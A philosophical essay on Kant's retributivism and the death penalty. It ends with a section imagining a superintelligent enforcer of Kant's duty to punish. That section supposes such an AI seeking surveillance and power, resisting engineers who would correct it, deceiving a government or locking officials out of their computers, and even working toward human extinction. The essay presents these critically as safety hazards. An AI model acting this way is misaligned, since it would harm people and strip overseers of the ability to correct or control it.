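Kant thinks there are crimes a court may not return in kind, even when it could. Punishing rape with rape, for example, would itself be a crime against humanity (6:362–363). He also rules out quartering a man, having dogs tear him apart, or cutting off his nose and ears (6:463), and he requires executioners to avoid any mistreatment that would make the humanity in the condemned man abominable (6:333). Vilhauer treats this limit as a separate principle of respect for persons, which holds even where breaking it would match the punishment more exactly to the crime, so a torturer suffers less than he inflicted.

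The principle allows some humiliation. Kant thinks every punishment rightly wounds the offender's sense of honour, because he must submit to force he may not resist. Making a proud man kiss a hand humbles only him, whereas cutting off his nose treats a human body as contemptible. Wolff's costume for thieves falls somewhere in between, and Kant gives no test for deciding whether it is permissible.

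It is also unclear what protection a criminal keeps after forfeiting his civil standing. Kant says that a court may make a convict the property of another citizen, who may sell him or use him as he likes, except for shameful purposes. The owner controls the convict's powers but not his life or limbs (6:330). This is hard to reconcile with Kant's claim on the next page that a person's innate personality protects him from being treated as an object of property. Vilhauer points out that criminals cannot lose all their rights on Kant's theory, because then no punishment could be a crime against them. They must keep some core of personality, but that core is rather small if they can still be sold. Hüning has a similar worry about the enslaved thief, who is supposed to have an innate right to be his own master (6:237–238).

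Kant's substitutes for the forbidden penalties are worse. He prescribes castration for rape and pederasty, and permanent expulsion from civil society for bestiality. Oberer thinks that in prescribing castration Kant returns to material retaliation without noticing. Even as material retaliation it is strange, because it attacks the part of the body the rapist used instead of copying what he did. If a court may not cut off a man's nose, it is hard to see why it may castrate him. Expulsion for bestiality has a further problem, because the offender has not infringed any other person's freedom, which is what right is supposed to protect. Readers can reject both penalties and keep the principle of respect, which gives them a reason to reject castration.

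### Hard cases

Suppose a man with one eye puts out one of his victim's two eyes. If the court takes his remaining eye, it copies the act but does him far more harm than he did, because he is now blind. If a man with two eyes blinds a one-eyed victim, taking one of his eyes does him too little harm. Kant's treatment of insults suggests that the punishment should match the effects of the crime. Because he bans mutilation, his view also suggests that the court should find an equally bad penalty other than taking an eye.

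Bambauer and Roth (2021) propose measuring the harm of a crime by asking people how much prison time they would endure to avoid being its victim. If the usual answer for losing an eye were four years, the harm would be measured as four years in prison. They aim to prevent grossly excessive sentences, and they find it odd that large corporations that commit civil wrongs are better protected against overpunishment than criminal defendants are.

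In *Unlocking Lex Talionis*, Lewis (2025) goes further and tries to make equality itself usable. As Bennett (2026) explains the proposal in *What do we need from an account of lex talionis*, the seriousness of a crime is the harm it risked multiplied by the probability of that harm, the offender's degree of control, and the badness of his motive, each rated between 0 and 1. The sentence should then reduce the offender's well-being by the same amount. With invented numbers, a harm of 100, a probability of 0.5, control of 0.8 and a motive of 0.5 give a seriousness of 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20.

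Bennett doubts that anyone can put control and wickedness on a numerical scale. He also objects that harm depends on things the offender had no part in. Rape may harm a victim more if her neighbours stigmatize her and she gets poor care, and on Lewis's formula this could lengthen the rapist's sentence. Better measurement would not remove this objection. A superintelligence might predict exactly how much a month in a cell would hurt a particular man, but it would still have to decide whether the punishment should match the crime in hurt, lost freedom or something else.

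Someone who murders ten people raises a different problem, because he has only one life to lose. Kant discusses the reverse case, in which many people join in one murder, and says that all of them must die, though he makes an exception when there are very many (6:334). Since ten people may therefore be executed for one murder, Kant evidently holds each offender answerable for his own deed rather than balancing the total deaths on each side. But a man who has committed ten murders can answer for only one of them with his life, and the court may not make his execution crueller to cover the rest. A deterrence theorist would worry that he has no reason to spare the witnesses, because the penalty cannot rise after the first murder. Kant would not think this makes the sentence unjust, but he should be troubled that nine of the murders add nothing to the sentence.

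How severely a court should punish an attempted crime depends on what the punishment is supposed to match. If a man fires at his neighbour and misses, and the neighbour never notices, he has inflicted no evil, so under Kant's formula (6:332) there is nothing to return. But Kant also says that sentences should be proportionate to "inner wickedness" (6:333), and, leaving aside how a court could know this, the man who missed may be as wicked as one who hit. Kant does not mention attempts in his pages on punishment. Under Lewis's formula, only the harm risked counts, so a near miss is exactly as serious as a killing with the same odds, control and motive. If equality were applied literally, an official would shoot at the offender once, from the same distance, and release him if the bullet missed.

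Finally, suppose that a fraudster takes one euro from each of a million people. Kant leaves fraud committed before the victim's eyes to the civil courts, but he treats counterfeiting as a public crime because it endangers the whole commonwealth (6:331). A fraud on this scale looks more like counterfeiting, but the classification only determines which court hears the case. Returning the money would leave the fraudster where he started, so the punishment has to be something more. Suppose the court asks each victim how long they would spend in prison to save a euro, and adds up the answers to set the sentence. Most will say no time at all, and if all of them did, the sentence would be zero. If each would accept one minute, it would be 694 days. Nobody can answer such a question reliably to the minute, so the sentence could be almost any length. Bennett notes that it is also unclear how Lewis's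 formula would handle such diffuse harms.

### A ceiling and a floor

These difficulties matter less to someone who uses equality only to set a maximum, because even a rough estimate can show that a sentence is ten times too long. Fish (2008), in *An eye for an eye*, argues that the Old Testament rule was itself a principle of restraint and proportionality, and that people have mistaken it for a barbaric demand for retribution in kind. Lewis concludes that respecting equality as a limit would cut US imprisonment for crimes other than homicide at least tenfold.

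For Kant, equality is also a minimum. His warning to judges at 6:331 covers reducing a penalty as well as dropping it, so a judge who punishes a thief too lightly does an injustice, just as Engelhard does when he hangs him. This makes the rule much harder to apply. A judge who is unsure whether a crime deserves three years or five can stay within a maximum by choosing three, but if equality is also a minimum, either choice may be unjust.

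The argument against Wolff does not support the floor on punishment. An unlimited right to punish threatens the criminal, but he has no complaint if the court gives him less than he deserves. Kant's better argument concerns a rich man who can afford the fine for insulting people. If he pays it and goes on insulting them, he is in effect buying permission to treat them as inferiors. That is a good reason for a penalty he will feel, but it does not show that the penalty must hurt him as much as he hurt them. To borrow Bennett's comparison, gratitude for a favour does not require returning one of exactly the same size.

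Kant's limits on cruelty also lower the minimum punishment, because they forbid a court to do to a torturer all that he did to his victim. An enforcer that adopted Kant's demand for equality without those limits would be obliged to torture him.

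## Kant's case for executing murderers

Kant has courts replace penalties that would be inhuman, but he allows no replacement for murder. A murderer must die, Kant says, because even the most miserable life has nothing in common with death, so only execution makes the penalty equal to the crime (6:333). The argument needs four premises:

1. A court must give each criminal a penalty equal to his crime.
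2. Execution is equal to murder.
3. No other penalty is equal to murder.
4. Execution is a penalty the state may use, unlike rape or mutilation.

Kant states the first three and seems to take the fourth for granted, though he does ban cruel methods. Together, the four require the state to execute every murderer, leaving aside a few killings that he treats separately.

Most of Kant's interpreters reject this conclusion. Jean-Christophe Merle wrote in 2000 that hardly any of them would still defend it. In *Kant's Justification of the Death Penalty Reconsidered* (2010), Yost argues that the conclusion does follow from Kant's other views, although he thinks capital punishment is unjust. The dispute continues in *Kant on Dignity, Enlightenment, and Punishment* (Contemporary Studies in Kantian Philosophy, 2024), which includes essays by Karl Ameriks on the difficulties that dignity raises for Kant's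 view and by Ryan Lee on why Kant supports the death penalty.

The third premise is odd, given that Kant accepts kissing the victim's hand as an equal punishment for an insult. If a punishment for insult only has to do similar harm, a sufficiently long prison sentence might be enough for murder. Yost, building on the philosopher Thomas Hill, replies that courts should punish a crime in kind whenever they decently can, because then nobody has to estimate how bad a penalty is. The worse the crime, the more injustice a mistaken estimate does, and murder is among the worst because it destroys a being capable of morality.

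This is a reason to prefer execution, but it doesn't show that there is no substitute. Kant does not follow the rule consistently, since he sends the nobleman who beats a commoner to solitary confinement when the court could easily have had him beaten. Execution is also a less exact match than it looks, because an eighty-year-old executed for murdering a child loses only a few years of life, while the child lost perhaps seventy.

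### The rebels of 1745

Yost offers Kant a second argument for execution, in which crimes and penalties are ranked by severity and the worst crime receives the worst penalty that morality allows. He thinks Kant would rank execution as the worst, because Kant writes in the *Anthropology* (1798) that love of life is our strongest impulse. But an example Kant gives suggests that some people fear other penalties more than death.

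In 1745 supporters of the exiled House of Stuart rebelled in Scotland, and the government later beheaded several of them, including Lord Balmerino. Kant supposes that Balmerino and some others believed they were doing their duty to the Stuarts, while the rest were pursuing private interests. He imagines a court that lets each rebel choose between death and convict labour for life. In Kant's view, the man of honour would choose death because he values honour more than life, while the scoundrel would choose labour because he thinks a shameful life is better than none.

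Kant thinks the scoundrel is guiltier and should suffer more. If the court condemns both men to labour, the man of honour suffers more, which is the wrong way round. If it executes both, the scoundrel suffers more. Kant concludes that death is the best equalizer of punishment and crime when a court has to sentence many conspirators at once. He adds that nobody condemned to death for murder has ever complained that the sentence was too harsh, and that people would laugh at anyone who did. (Prisoners on death row now make this complaint regularly in their appeals.)

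The example compares only two sentences. A court could also give the man of honour ten years of labour and the scoundrel thirty, which would put their suffering in the right order without killing anyone. Getting the order right also doesn't show that death is the right amount of punishment for either man. And Kant assumes that the less guilty rebels mind death less. A nineteen-year-old who joined out of loyalty and is terrified of dying would choose labour, so execution would punish him as harshly as the scoundrel.

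The case also does not support the third premise, because rebellion isn't murder and execution does not repay it in kind. Kant instead compares how much each penalty hurts, and by that measure a man of honour would find life in a labour camp worse than death.

### Beccaria's objection and Kant's reply

Kant is responding here to the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, whose 1764 book *Of Crimes and Punishments* was the best-known attack on the death penalty. Beccaria holds that laws get their authority from a contract in which each person gives up the smallest possible portion of his liberty. He argues that nobody would include his life in that portion, since life is the greatest good he has. He adds that people commonly deny that a man has a right to kill himself, and a man cannot hand over a right he does not have. He concludes that an execution is an act of war by a nation against one of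 its citizens. He allows it only when a prisoner's connections make him a danger to the state even in custody, as might happen on the verge of revolution.

Beccaria also argues that lifelong penal slavery deters better than death, because spectators see it every day, while an execution is soon over. Kant ignores this argument, presumably because he does not think deterrence can make a penalty just.

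Kant calls Beccaria's contract argument sophistry (6:335). He says that a person is punished because he willed a punishable act, not because he willed the punishment. If I say that I will to be punished if I murder someone, I mean only that I submit with everyone else to the laws, some of which will be penal laws. If the right to punish rested on the criminal's promise, he would also have to decide whether he deserved punishment, and so would be his own judge. In Kant's view, Beccaria confuses the criminal's own rational judgment that he must forfeit his life with a decision to take his own life.

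The reply is right about promises. In *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide*, Ataner credits the Kant scholar Arthur Ripstein with a helpful comparison. A borrower who puts up his house as security gives the lender the power to take it if he defaults, whether or not he agrees at the time, rather than promising to hand it over.

But a borrower cannot put up some things as security, and Ataner gives the borrower's own body and freedom as examples. Beccaria's question is whether life is another. Kant cannot dismiss it as irrelevant, because he says elsewhere that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it (8:297). His reply explains how people can will a penal law without willing their own punishment, but it doesn't show that they could will a law that punishes murder with death. A citizen might accept the risk of execution because the law makes others less likely to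 kill him, but Kant needs a reason that would hold even if executions protected nobody.

### Execution and suicide

Ataner thinks Kant's own ethics supports Beccaria's side of the argument. Kant forbids suicide because someone who destroys the moral subject in his own person roots out morality itself from the world, as far as he can (6:422–423). Practical reason cannot authorize destroying the being through which it exists. In Kant's theory, public law also comes from practical reason, through the united will of the people. Ataner argues that if I cannot rationally adopt a maxim of killing myself, then I cannot as a citizen enact a law under which the state kills me.

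Kant might answer that the part of each of us that makes the law and the part capable of crime are in a sense different persons. Ataner replies that they share one body, so the hangman cannot kill one without killing the other. The murderer also remained rational when he committed his crime, because he must have acted freely for anyone to be able to punish him for it. He loses his civil personality but keeps his innate one.

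Ataner's argument is weakest where it moves from suicide to legislation. Someone who kills himself aims at his own death, but a citizen who votes for a capital law may hope that everyone obeys it and nobody dies. Ataner also grants that killing in self-defence and altruistic self-sacrifice can be rational, so he can object only to choices that make death itself the goal. He argues that execution is such a choice, since an executioner whose prisoner survives has failed. A defender of Kant would say that the goal is justice. On that view the death is a means to justice, and the question is still whether the state may use this means.

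Ataner's second argument rests on the limits of right. Kant's state may restrict only people's outward freedom, and Ataner thinks coercion presupposes a person who still exists to be coerced. He says that calling execution a hindrance to freedom is like calling brain death a hindrance to thinking. But a police officer who kills a gunman during an attack also ends his inner life, and this surely hinders a hindrance to freedom. The argument works better against killing a prisoner who is already in a cell, because there is no longer an attack to stop.

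### Whether a murderer could choose to die

Other critics say that execution fails to respect the murderer as a person, since it turns a being who is an end in himself into a corpse. Yost replies that Kant places absolute value on rational agency, and that life matters because we need it to exercise that agency. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, a prince orders a man to give false evidence against his neighbour and threatens to execute him if he refuses. The man can't be sure what he would do, but he knows that he could refuse. Van Gorkom, in *Derrida and Kant's staging of capital punishment*, finds the same connection between morality and self-sacrifice throughout the *Critique*'s references to the death penalty.

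The story shows that life is not an absolute value, but it doesn't show that the state may take it. The man in the story would willingly give up his own life to avoid doing wrong, whereas the state would be executing a murderer who wants to live.

Yost therefore proposes that a punishment is compatible with someone's dignity if she could, as a rational being, will it for herself. He then imagines a murderer in the place of Kant's honourable rebel. She realizes that she has denied her victim's freedom completely and permanently, and that she is capable of doing it again. She cannot bear to live with this stain on her honour, and Kant forbids suicide, so she welcomes execution. Yost says that sparing her would keep her in dishonour and treat her like a child or an animal.

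Kant's example gives this less support than it seems to. Balmerino believed he had done his duty, so he wants to escape the shame of convict labour, not of his crime. Yost also quotes students' notes of Kant's lectures, where Kant says that a man should give up his life rather than dishonour the humanity in his person (27:377). But that man prevents a disgrace by dying, while a murderer has already committed one and cannot undo it by dying.

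She might just as well conclude that honour requires her to live, admit what she did and make what amends she can. In *The Lex Talionis, the Purgative Rationale, and the Death Penalty*, Lenta (2015) thinks repentance is valuable in itself and argues that a community should give even the worst offenders as long as possible to repent.

Yost could say that he needs only a murderer who *could* choose death, and some remorseful murderers do. But a remorseful torturer might ask for torture, which Kant forbids whoever asks for it. Yost rules this out by saying that a fully rational person would never will anything contrary to her dignity. In that case we have to know whether execution is contrary to her dignity before we can tell whether she could will it, and the test was supposed to settle that. (Yost doubts, incidentally, that the state may execute rebels, because a rebellion that fails leaves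 the legal order standing.)

In *Dignity and the Death Penalty in the US Supreme Court*, Malkani finds that the court has generally used the term "dignity" to uphold capital punishment.

### Keeping equality without execution

Kant's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If it is false and the state may not kill a prisoner, the third premise could still be true, in which case no permissible penalty would equal murder. The court would then do what Kant tells it to do with a rapist and look for the nearest penalty it may use, because the lack of an equal penalty cannot make a forbidden one permissible.

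Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Capital Punishment*, a review of Yost's later book, reports his argument that murder is a special case. A court can punish torture with a devastating prison sentence without copying its physical details, but no sentence that leaves a murderer alive can reproduce the taking of a life. That is true, but a prison sentence doesn't reproduce torture either. We accept prison as a substitute because torturing the torturer is wrong, and if execution were wrong, we would have the same reason to accept a substitute for it.

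Neither side has proved its case about the fourth premise. But killing someone is ordinarily among the worst things a person can do to another, so the burden of proof is on those who say the state may do it. Yost's argument from honour does not meet that burden. A Kantian can therefore keep the law of retribution and reject execution, provided she interprets the law as Kant does for rape, as requiring the closest penalty that respect for persons allows.

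Some philosophers go further and say that prison can equal murder. Matthew Kramer, whom Lenta discusses, thinks murder is wrong because it ends all the victim's chances of future good experiences. He argues that life in bleak solitary confinement without parole would do the same to the murderer, and that the state must choose it because it is milder than death. Lenta answers that even this prisoner may enjoy a meal or a memory, so the punishment doesn't fully equal the murder. If the prison were grim enough to prevent that, it would be worse than death, as John Stuart Mill thought when he compared life imprisonment to a "living tomb". Kramer's principle that the state must choose the milder punishment would then require execution. Lenta also doubts that such confinement is permissible, because it can drive people mad.

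Jeffrey Reiman's proposal, which Lenta also reports, is less demanding. Reiman thinks a range of penalties is just for each crime. The most severe penalty in the range equals the crime, and life imprisonment for murder, though less severe, is still within it. This avoids the competition in misery, but Kant could not accept the proposal as it stands, because he treats equality as a minimum as well as a maximum.

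### Executing the wrong person

The argument so far has assumed that the court convicted the right person. In the United States, DNA evidence exonerated 375 people between 1989 and 2022, according to Innocence Project figures cited in Yost's *The Impermissibility of Execution* (2023). Twenty-one of them had been on death row. More than half of those wrongly convicted of murder had confessed.

Yost's own case against the death penalty starts from such mistakes. He argues that a state that punishes someone wrongly must compensate him and give him back control over his life. It can do both for a prisoner. If it executes an innocent father, it can pay his daughter a million dollars, which may be what he would have wanted most, but it can't give him back his life. He concludes that uncertain courts should risk punishing too little rather than too much, especially when they could never correct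 the mistake.

Yost thinks this rules out execution in every case, including those that look certain. His example is a school shooter who was recorded on camera and confessed. The evidence may be conclusive, but legislators cannot write a rule that picks out only such cases, because cases with hidden errors also look certain at the time. The more monstrous the crime, the more reason there is to doubt the killer's sanity. In 2010 he was more cautious and thought that the risk of error might justify a moratorium while the courts improved, but that it could not show what was wrong with execution itself.

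Sudarshan objects in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia* that if irrevocable mistakes rule out the death penalty, they also rule out voluntary euthanasia. That is a problem only for people who accept euthanasia, and Kant would be unlikely to accept it because he forbade suicide.

A strict retributivist could object to Yost's argument for a different reason. If a hundred convicted murderers are each 99% likely to be guilty, about ninety-nine of them are guilty, and imprisoning all hundred gives those ninety-nine less than Kant says they deserve. Yost replies that when a judge cannot tell which sentence fits the crime, the lighter one is no less just. That works for a judge who is evenly torn, but one who is 99% sure has good reason to think the lighter sentence is wrong. Kant does not say how to weigh punishing the guilty too lightly against executing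 the innocent. He could point out that a court can correct the first injustice, since it can still execute an imprisoned murderer if the doubt disappears. For a strict retributivist, the risk of error is therefore a reason to delay executions rather than to abolish the death penalty.

The risk of wrongful conviction also becomes a weaker reason against execution as courts make fewer mistakes. Abumusab, Sirbu and Floridi (2025), in *Execution by Lethal Autonomous Mechanism*, warn that arguments against capital punishment might lead to executions by AI, which they think must be prevented. This might happen if the main complaint is that humans are careless or biased, because someone will offer a machine that is neither. If the machine is good enough at establishing guilt, only an objection to execution itself, such as Ataner's, would be a reason to spare a murderer.

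## What a superintelligence with a strict duty to punish would do

Suppose a superintelligence accepts Kant's duty to punish as he states it, sets penalties by his rule of equality and has the power to carry them out. Suppose too that it lawfully holds the office of judge and never mistakes an innocent person for a guilty one. These last two assumptions are very generous, but they let us see what the duty alone would lead to. Almost nobody has written about such an agent, so we have to infer its conduct from what Kant says about human courts.

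### One old murder

In 1994 a baker poisoned her business partner. The doctor attributed the death to a weak heart, the family cremated the body, and the police never investigated. She is now sixty-three, employs nine people, regrets what she did and has never harmed anyone else.

A superintelligence could probably find the poisoner easily, for instance by comparing a pharmacy's old sales ledger with the symptoms her partner described in a letter. It is less clear whether it would have to look for her. The murderer on Kant's island is already in prison, and Kant does not tell courts there to hunt for criminals whom nobody suspects. But if the enforcer comes across the ledger and the letter while doing something else, it cannot ignore them just because the crime is old. Many legal systems set time limits for prosecuting some crimes, partly because memories fade and partly because people change.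 The first reason does not apply to an enforcer with perfect evidence, and the second does not change what she deserves for the poisoning.

At the trial, the enforcer must establish that she freely killed her partner before it may consider whether punishing her would do any good. The crime then determines the sentence, which for murder is death. The enforcer cannot reduce the sentence because she is remorseful, has nine employees, or offers to identify the man who sold her the poison.

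Suppose her brother needs a kidney and hers is the only match. Kant's objection to the medical experiments rules out sparing her life in exchange for the kidney. The enforcer could perhaps delay the execution a month for the operation, because she would still get the full sentence. The islanders have a deadline because their court is about to disappear, whereas a superintelligence might go on judging for centuries. But it could not wait indefinitely. If it executed her at ninety-five, a week before she would have died anyway, it would take almost nothing from her, and the penalty would no longer equal the crime.

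The execution would be quick and free of mistreatment. The enforcer could then help her employees find other work, since Kant does not object to caring about people's welfare as long as it does not affect the sentence.

### How many murderers are alive

The world's homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). That is roughly 418,000 victims in a population of about 8.2 billion. The rate was higher in 2000, at 6.9, but the population was smaller, so the yearly number of victims has changed less than the rate. That number has averaged about 430,000 this century, according to an earlier UN study reported by the trade publication Professional Security.

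We can estimate how many living people have committed murder by multiplying the number of homicide victims a year by the share of those killings that are murders, the number of new murderers per victim, and the average number of years a murderer lives after the crime. This assumes that the yearly numbers were about the same in earlier decades.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide victims a year | 400,000 | 430,000 | 450,000 |
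| Share that are murders | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| New murderers per victim | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Years lived afterwards | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Living murderers | 4.0 million | 11.3 million | 24.3 million |

Only the first row comes from data, and some of that is estimated. UNODC's *Metadata Information Intentional Homicide* (2026), the UN crime office's guide to its figures, explains that the office fills gaps in some countries' records by repeating the nearest known rate. The second row is needed because UNODC also counts killings by people who meant only to cause serious injury, and many of these are not murders. Gangs raise the number of murderers per victim, and repeat killers lower it. The last assumption is that people tend to kill as young adults but often die earlier than their neighbours.

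On the middle assumptions, there are about 11.3 million living murderers, or one person in every 730. That is close to the total number of people in prison worldwide, which the UN Statistics Division puts at 11.6 million.

By comparison, Amnesty International's *Death sentences and executions 2025* counts 2,707 executions in 2025, up 78% from 1,518 the year before. The count excludes China, where Amnesty believes the state executes thousands of people a year. Amnesty attributes 1,257 of the recorded executions to drug offences, and Kant's rule gives no reason to kill a smuggler who has killed nobody. That leaves at most 1,450 executions for murder, against about 320,000 new murderers a year on the middle assumptions. Even if China executed another 10,000 murderers, states would be executing fewer than 4% of each year's new murderers.

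If the enforcer dealt with all 11.3 million within a year, it would execute about 31,000 people a day, and about 27 times as many over the year as died in all homicides in 2024. Kant allows an exception when very many people join in one murder, but most of these people acted separately, and it is unclear whether the exception would cover them.

### Why a moral machine might not be a safe one

An AI can follow moral rules and still be unsafe, as D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. This is a general reason not to be reassured if a defender of Kant says that these executions would be just, so only murderers have anything to fear. D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned if its behaviour largely follows rules with a good claim to count as moral, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few thick-skinned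 researchers is safe but not moral. A machine that sacrifices many human test subjects to maximize expected welfare may be following a respectable moral theory, but it is not safe.

D'Alessandro is mainly worried about deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are duties or wrongs for reasons other than the overall value of their consequences. His own cases don't involve punishment. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. Having a child brings about all the pains of that child's life as well as the pleasures, and the pleasures may not be vastly greater, so it seems to follow that people should not have children. A powerful AI that accepted this argument might try to bring about human extinction, perhaps by persuading us to stop reproducing. D'Alessandro finds a similar danger in theories that forbid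 harming people without their consent. He also objects that theories on which a million deaths are no worse than one give an AI no special reason to avoid a catastrophe.

The strict enforcer is a more straightforward example than D'Alessandro's AI, which reaches its dangerous conclusion through a series of disputed premises. The designers of that AI might never have noticed that the premises led there. Kant says outright that murderers must die, so anyone who gave a machine his penal doctrine would know that it included killing people, though they might not have worked out how many.

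D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the stakes are this high, partly because we could not be sure that we had made the AI moral. We would need the right rules and a reliable way of instilling them. The AI would also have to apply the rules correctly, and approximate the answer well where it could not apply them directly. If we were 90% confident of each of these four conditions, and they were independent, we should be only about 66% confident that all four held. Another reason is that we could later drop a safety measure that proved unnecessary, but could not undo 11 million executions.

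Even a strict retributivist who thinks delay leaves justice undone has reason to check the machine first, because a murderer who is alive next year can still receive his sentence then. D'Alessandro adds that ordinary people usually begin to doubt their favourite theory when they discover that it recommends a catastrophe. We cannot rely on a machine to do the same.

### A duty or a goal

At least 25,508 people were under sentence of death at the end of 2025, according to Amnesty International. An enforcer that only had to carry out sentences already passed by courts would have at most a few tens of thousands of people to deal with, excluding those in countries that hide their figures. If it had to find every murderer, it would have millions. Which task it takes on depends on whether Kant's principle gives it a duty or a goal.

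A duty binds the agent's own acts, as in "When I judge a guilty person, I will impose the punishment he deserves." A goal concerns the state of the world, such as "No guilty person goes unpunished." Both can require the same sentence for the baker once she is in court. But suppose a parliament decides to close the enforcer's court on a day when it has no cases left. An agent with only the duty has no reason to object, because it has sentenced everyone it had to sentence, while an agent with the goal has a strong reason to object, because every murderer it has not yet found will escape punishment.

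The goal also gives the agent a permanent reason to want surveillance and power. Suppose it identifies 90% of the world's 11.3 million murderers and catches 90% of those. It has then punished 81%, and about 2.1 million are still free. More cameras would help it identify the rest, and more control over borders, banks and police forces would help it catch them. Governments that refuse to cooperate are obstacles. An agent with only the duty could fully satisfy it by trying fifty cases a year and sentencing each correctly.

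The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the wording of its goal. If it wants to punish as much guilt as possible, it has a reason to let people commit murders, or even to tempt them, so that it can punish them. If it wants as little unpunished guilt as possible, preventing a murder is as good as punishing one, but so is a world without people, because nobody there is guilty of anything. Kant forbids killing the innocent, but that rule limits the agent's own acts and is not part of the goal itself.

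D'Alessandro raises two complications for the idea that a duty is harmless. The first is that an agent may care about its own future acts. Some philosophers think we should break a rule now if that is the only way to avoid breaking it more often later. Suppose the enforcer learns that engineers will alter it next month so that it pardons old murderers like the baker. If it wants to minimize its own failures to punish, it has a reason to resist the engineers. It then has a goal about its own record, which might make it hard to correct. But this goal gives it no reason to use cameras to find more offenders, because it can avoid failures without finding any, just as a judge can avoid passing lenient sentences by trying nobody.

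Second, someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people can hardly be indifferent to whether others kill them. D'Alessandro therefore expects a deontological AI to care somewhat whether humans follow its rules, and to encourage them to do so when it can without committing a serious wrong itself. Similarly, an enforcer might want human courts to punish murderers. It could campaign for extradition treaties and a camera on every street, and if it were superhumanly persuasive, it might get them. This complication is the more serious because it shows how an agent could start with the duty and come to care about the goal. How far it would go depends on how much weight it gives to other people's failures to punish.

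Kant's text mostly supports the duty, although "Each should receive what his deeds deserve" sounds like a goal. Kant lets the islanders leave as soon as they have punished the murderer in their prison, and if they fail to punish him, the blood guilt falls on them for their own omission. If they had the goal instead, they would have to search for undetected murderers before they left. They would also have a reason not to dissolve their state unless they were sure that the courts of their new countries would do at least as well. A designer who wanted to follow Kant would therefore have to avoid rewarding the machine for every guilty person it punished, since that would train it towards the goal.

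D'Alessandro mentions one more way Kantian rules might loosen. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard proposed that Kantian ethics needs special principles for dealing with evil, comparable to Kant's laws of war. On her view, you may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where his victim is, because telling him the truth would make you his tool. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that thinks it wrong to create people and learns that humans plan to use it to create vast numbers of them. It might regard disabling those humans as self-defence.

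An enforcer could reason in the same way if a government told it to destroy evidence against murderous generals. Obeying would make it a collaborator, so it might deceive the government or lock officials out of their own computers. But Korsgaard's principle only helps someone refuse to take part in an evil. It does not give them a right to punish the evildoer. The person who lies to the murderer at the door saves a life without punishing anyone. Kant's laws of war do not provide a right to punish either, because he says that no war between independent states can be punitive (6:347).

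### When punishment deters nobody

A superintelligence would also change what deterrence requires. On a simple model, a sentence's deterrent effect is its length multiplied by the chance of getting it. If the police catch one robber in twenty, Alfred's five-year sentence threatens the next robber with three months on average. If they catch every robber, a three-month sentence deters just as well. A deterrence theorist with a superintelligent police force could therefore make sentences much shorter. A strict enforcer would still impose five years on all twenty robbers, because better policing doesn't make a robbery less serious.

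If the enforcer became able to prevent every future crime, perhaps with Vilhauer's ticklebots, executing the baker would not deter anyone from murder, because any attempt would fail anyway. It would not protect her neighbours either, because she could no longer poison them. Any justification for executing her would have to rest on what she did in 1994.

The baker's case matches Kant's island, except that the islanders' prisoner might kill again if released and the baker will not. Anyone who agrees with Kant about the island only because the prisoner deserves to die should think that the baker and the other 11.3 million must die too. Readers who find that hard to accept may have agreed with Kant because the prisoner was dangerous, or because there was only one prisoner.

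Wood's reason for executing the last murderer is that a state should treat like cases alike. That does little to justify execution by the enforcer, because the world's courts execute only a tiny fraction of murderers. If we compare the baker with other murderers, fairness is a reason to let her live. The enforcer could reply that it was not responsible for those earlier cases and will treat everyone equally from now on. That would make its practice consistent, but it would not explain why it should start by executing people rather than imprisoning them.

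If people stopped committing murder, the number of living murderers would fall as they died, even without executions. The last one might be a man of 104 who had killed someone at 19. If a strict enforcer had overlooked him until then, it would execute him too.

### What the doctrine forbids

Kant's doctrine also protects people from the enforcer. If the baker runs away, the superintelligence cannot jail her daughter to make her come back, because the daughter has committed no crime. It cannot make an example of the baker by executing her in an especially frightening way. It also cannot make her death slow, even if the poison took two days to kill her partner.

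These limits matter more when the judge is a superintelligence, which might be able to punish people in ways that no hangman could. It might keep a torturer alive and in pain for a thousand years. Kant's principle of equality forbids this because the man did not torture anyone for that long, and the principle of respect for persons forbids torturing him at all. It is less clear whether a superintelligence that could revive the dead may execute a murderer once for each of his ten victims. Equality by itself would seem to favour doing so, and Kant had no reason to consider whether it would count as mistreatment.

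The ban on punishing the innocent is hard to follow if the enforcer can be wrong. D'Alessandro points out that an agent that may never risk breaking an absolute prohibition can do almost nothing, because nearly every act carries some risk. If it may accept a small risk, somebody has to choose how small, and the choice will be somewhat arbitrary. An enforcer that was 99.99% sure of guilt in each of 11.3 million cases would, on average, execute about 1,100 innocent people. It could avoid this only by sparing everyone, and then it would fail in its duty to punish the guilty.

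None of these limits restricts how the enforcer may look for criminals, since watching a billion innocent people does not punish any of them. Kant says elsewhere that the police may search a private home only in an emergency, and only if a higher authority authorizes them in each case (6:325). An enforcer that accepted this rule could not search everyone's house for old murder weapons, but its designers would have to include that passage along with the better-known ones about punishment.

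### People who would create a hell

A superintelligence with no views about punishment might still punish people on behalf of whoever controlled it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey that suggests some people would ask it for much more punishment than Kant would allow. The survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, did not report answering honestly, or gave an invalid age or badly inconsistent percentages, which left 1,084 people.

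One survey question was whether we should create hell to punish evil people if it did not already exist. Respondents counted as endorsing this only if they agreed on a seven-point scale, chose "forever" on a separate question about how long punishment should last, and said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever. By this measure, 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan endorsed creating hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

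The quality of the data is disputed. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks. In that unreliable sample, 51% agreed with the question about hell, but only about 10% of the sample also gave consistent answers to the other two. In an online discussion of the results, one reader argued that if so many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, those who remained after filtering were probably less reliable too. A researcher on the survey replied that people who answered at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that removing the attention checks made little difference to the main result.

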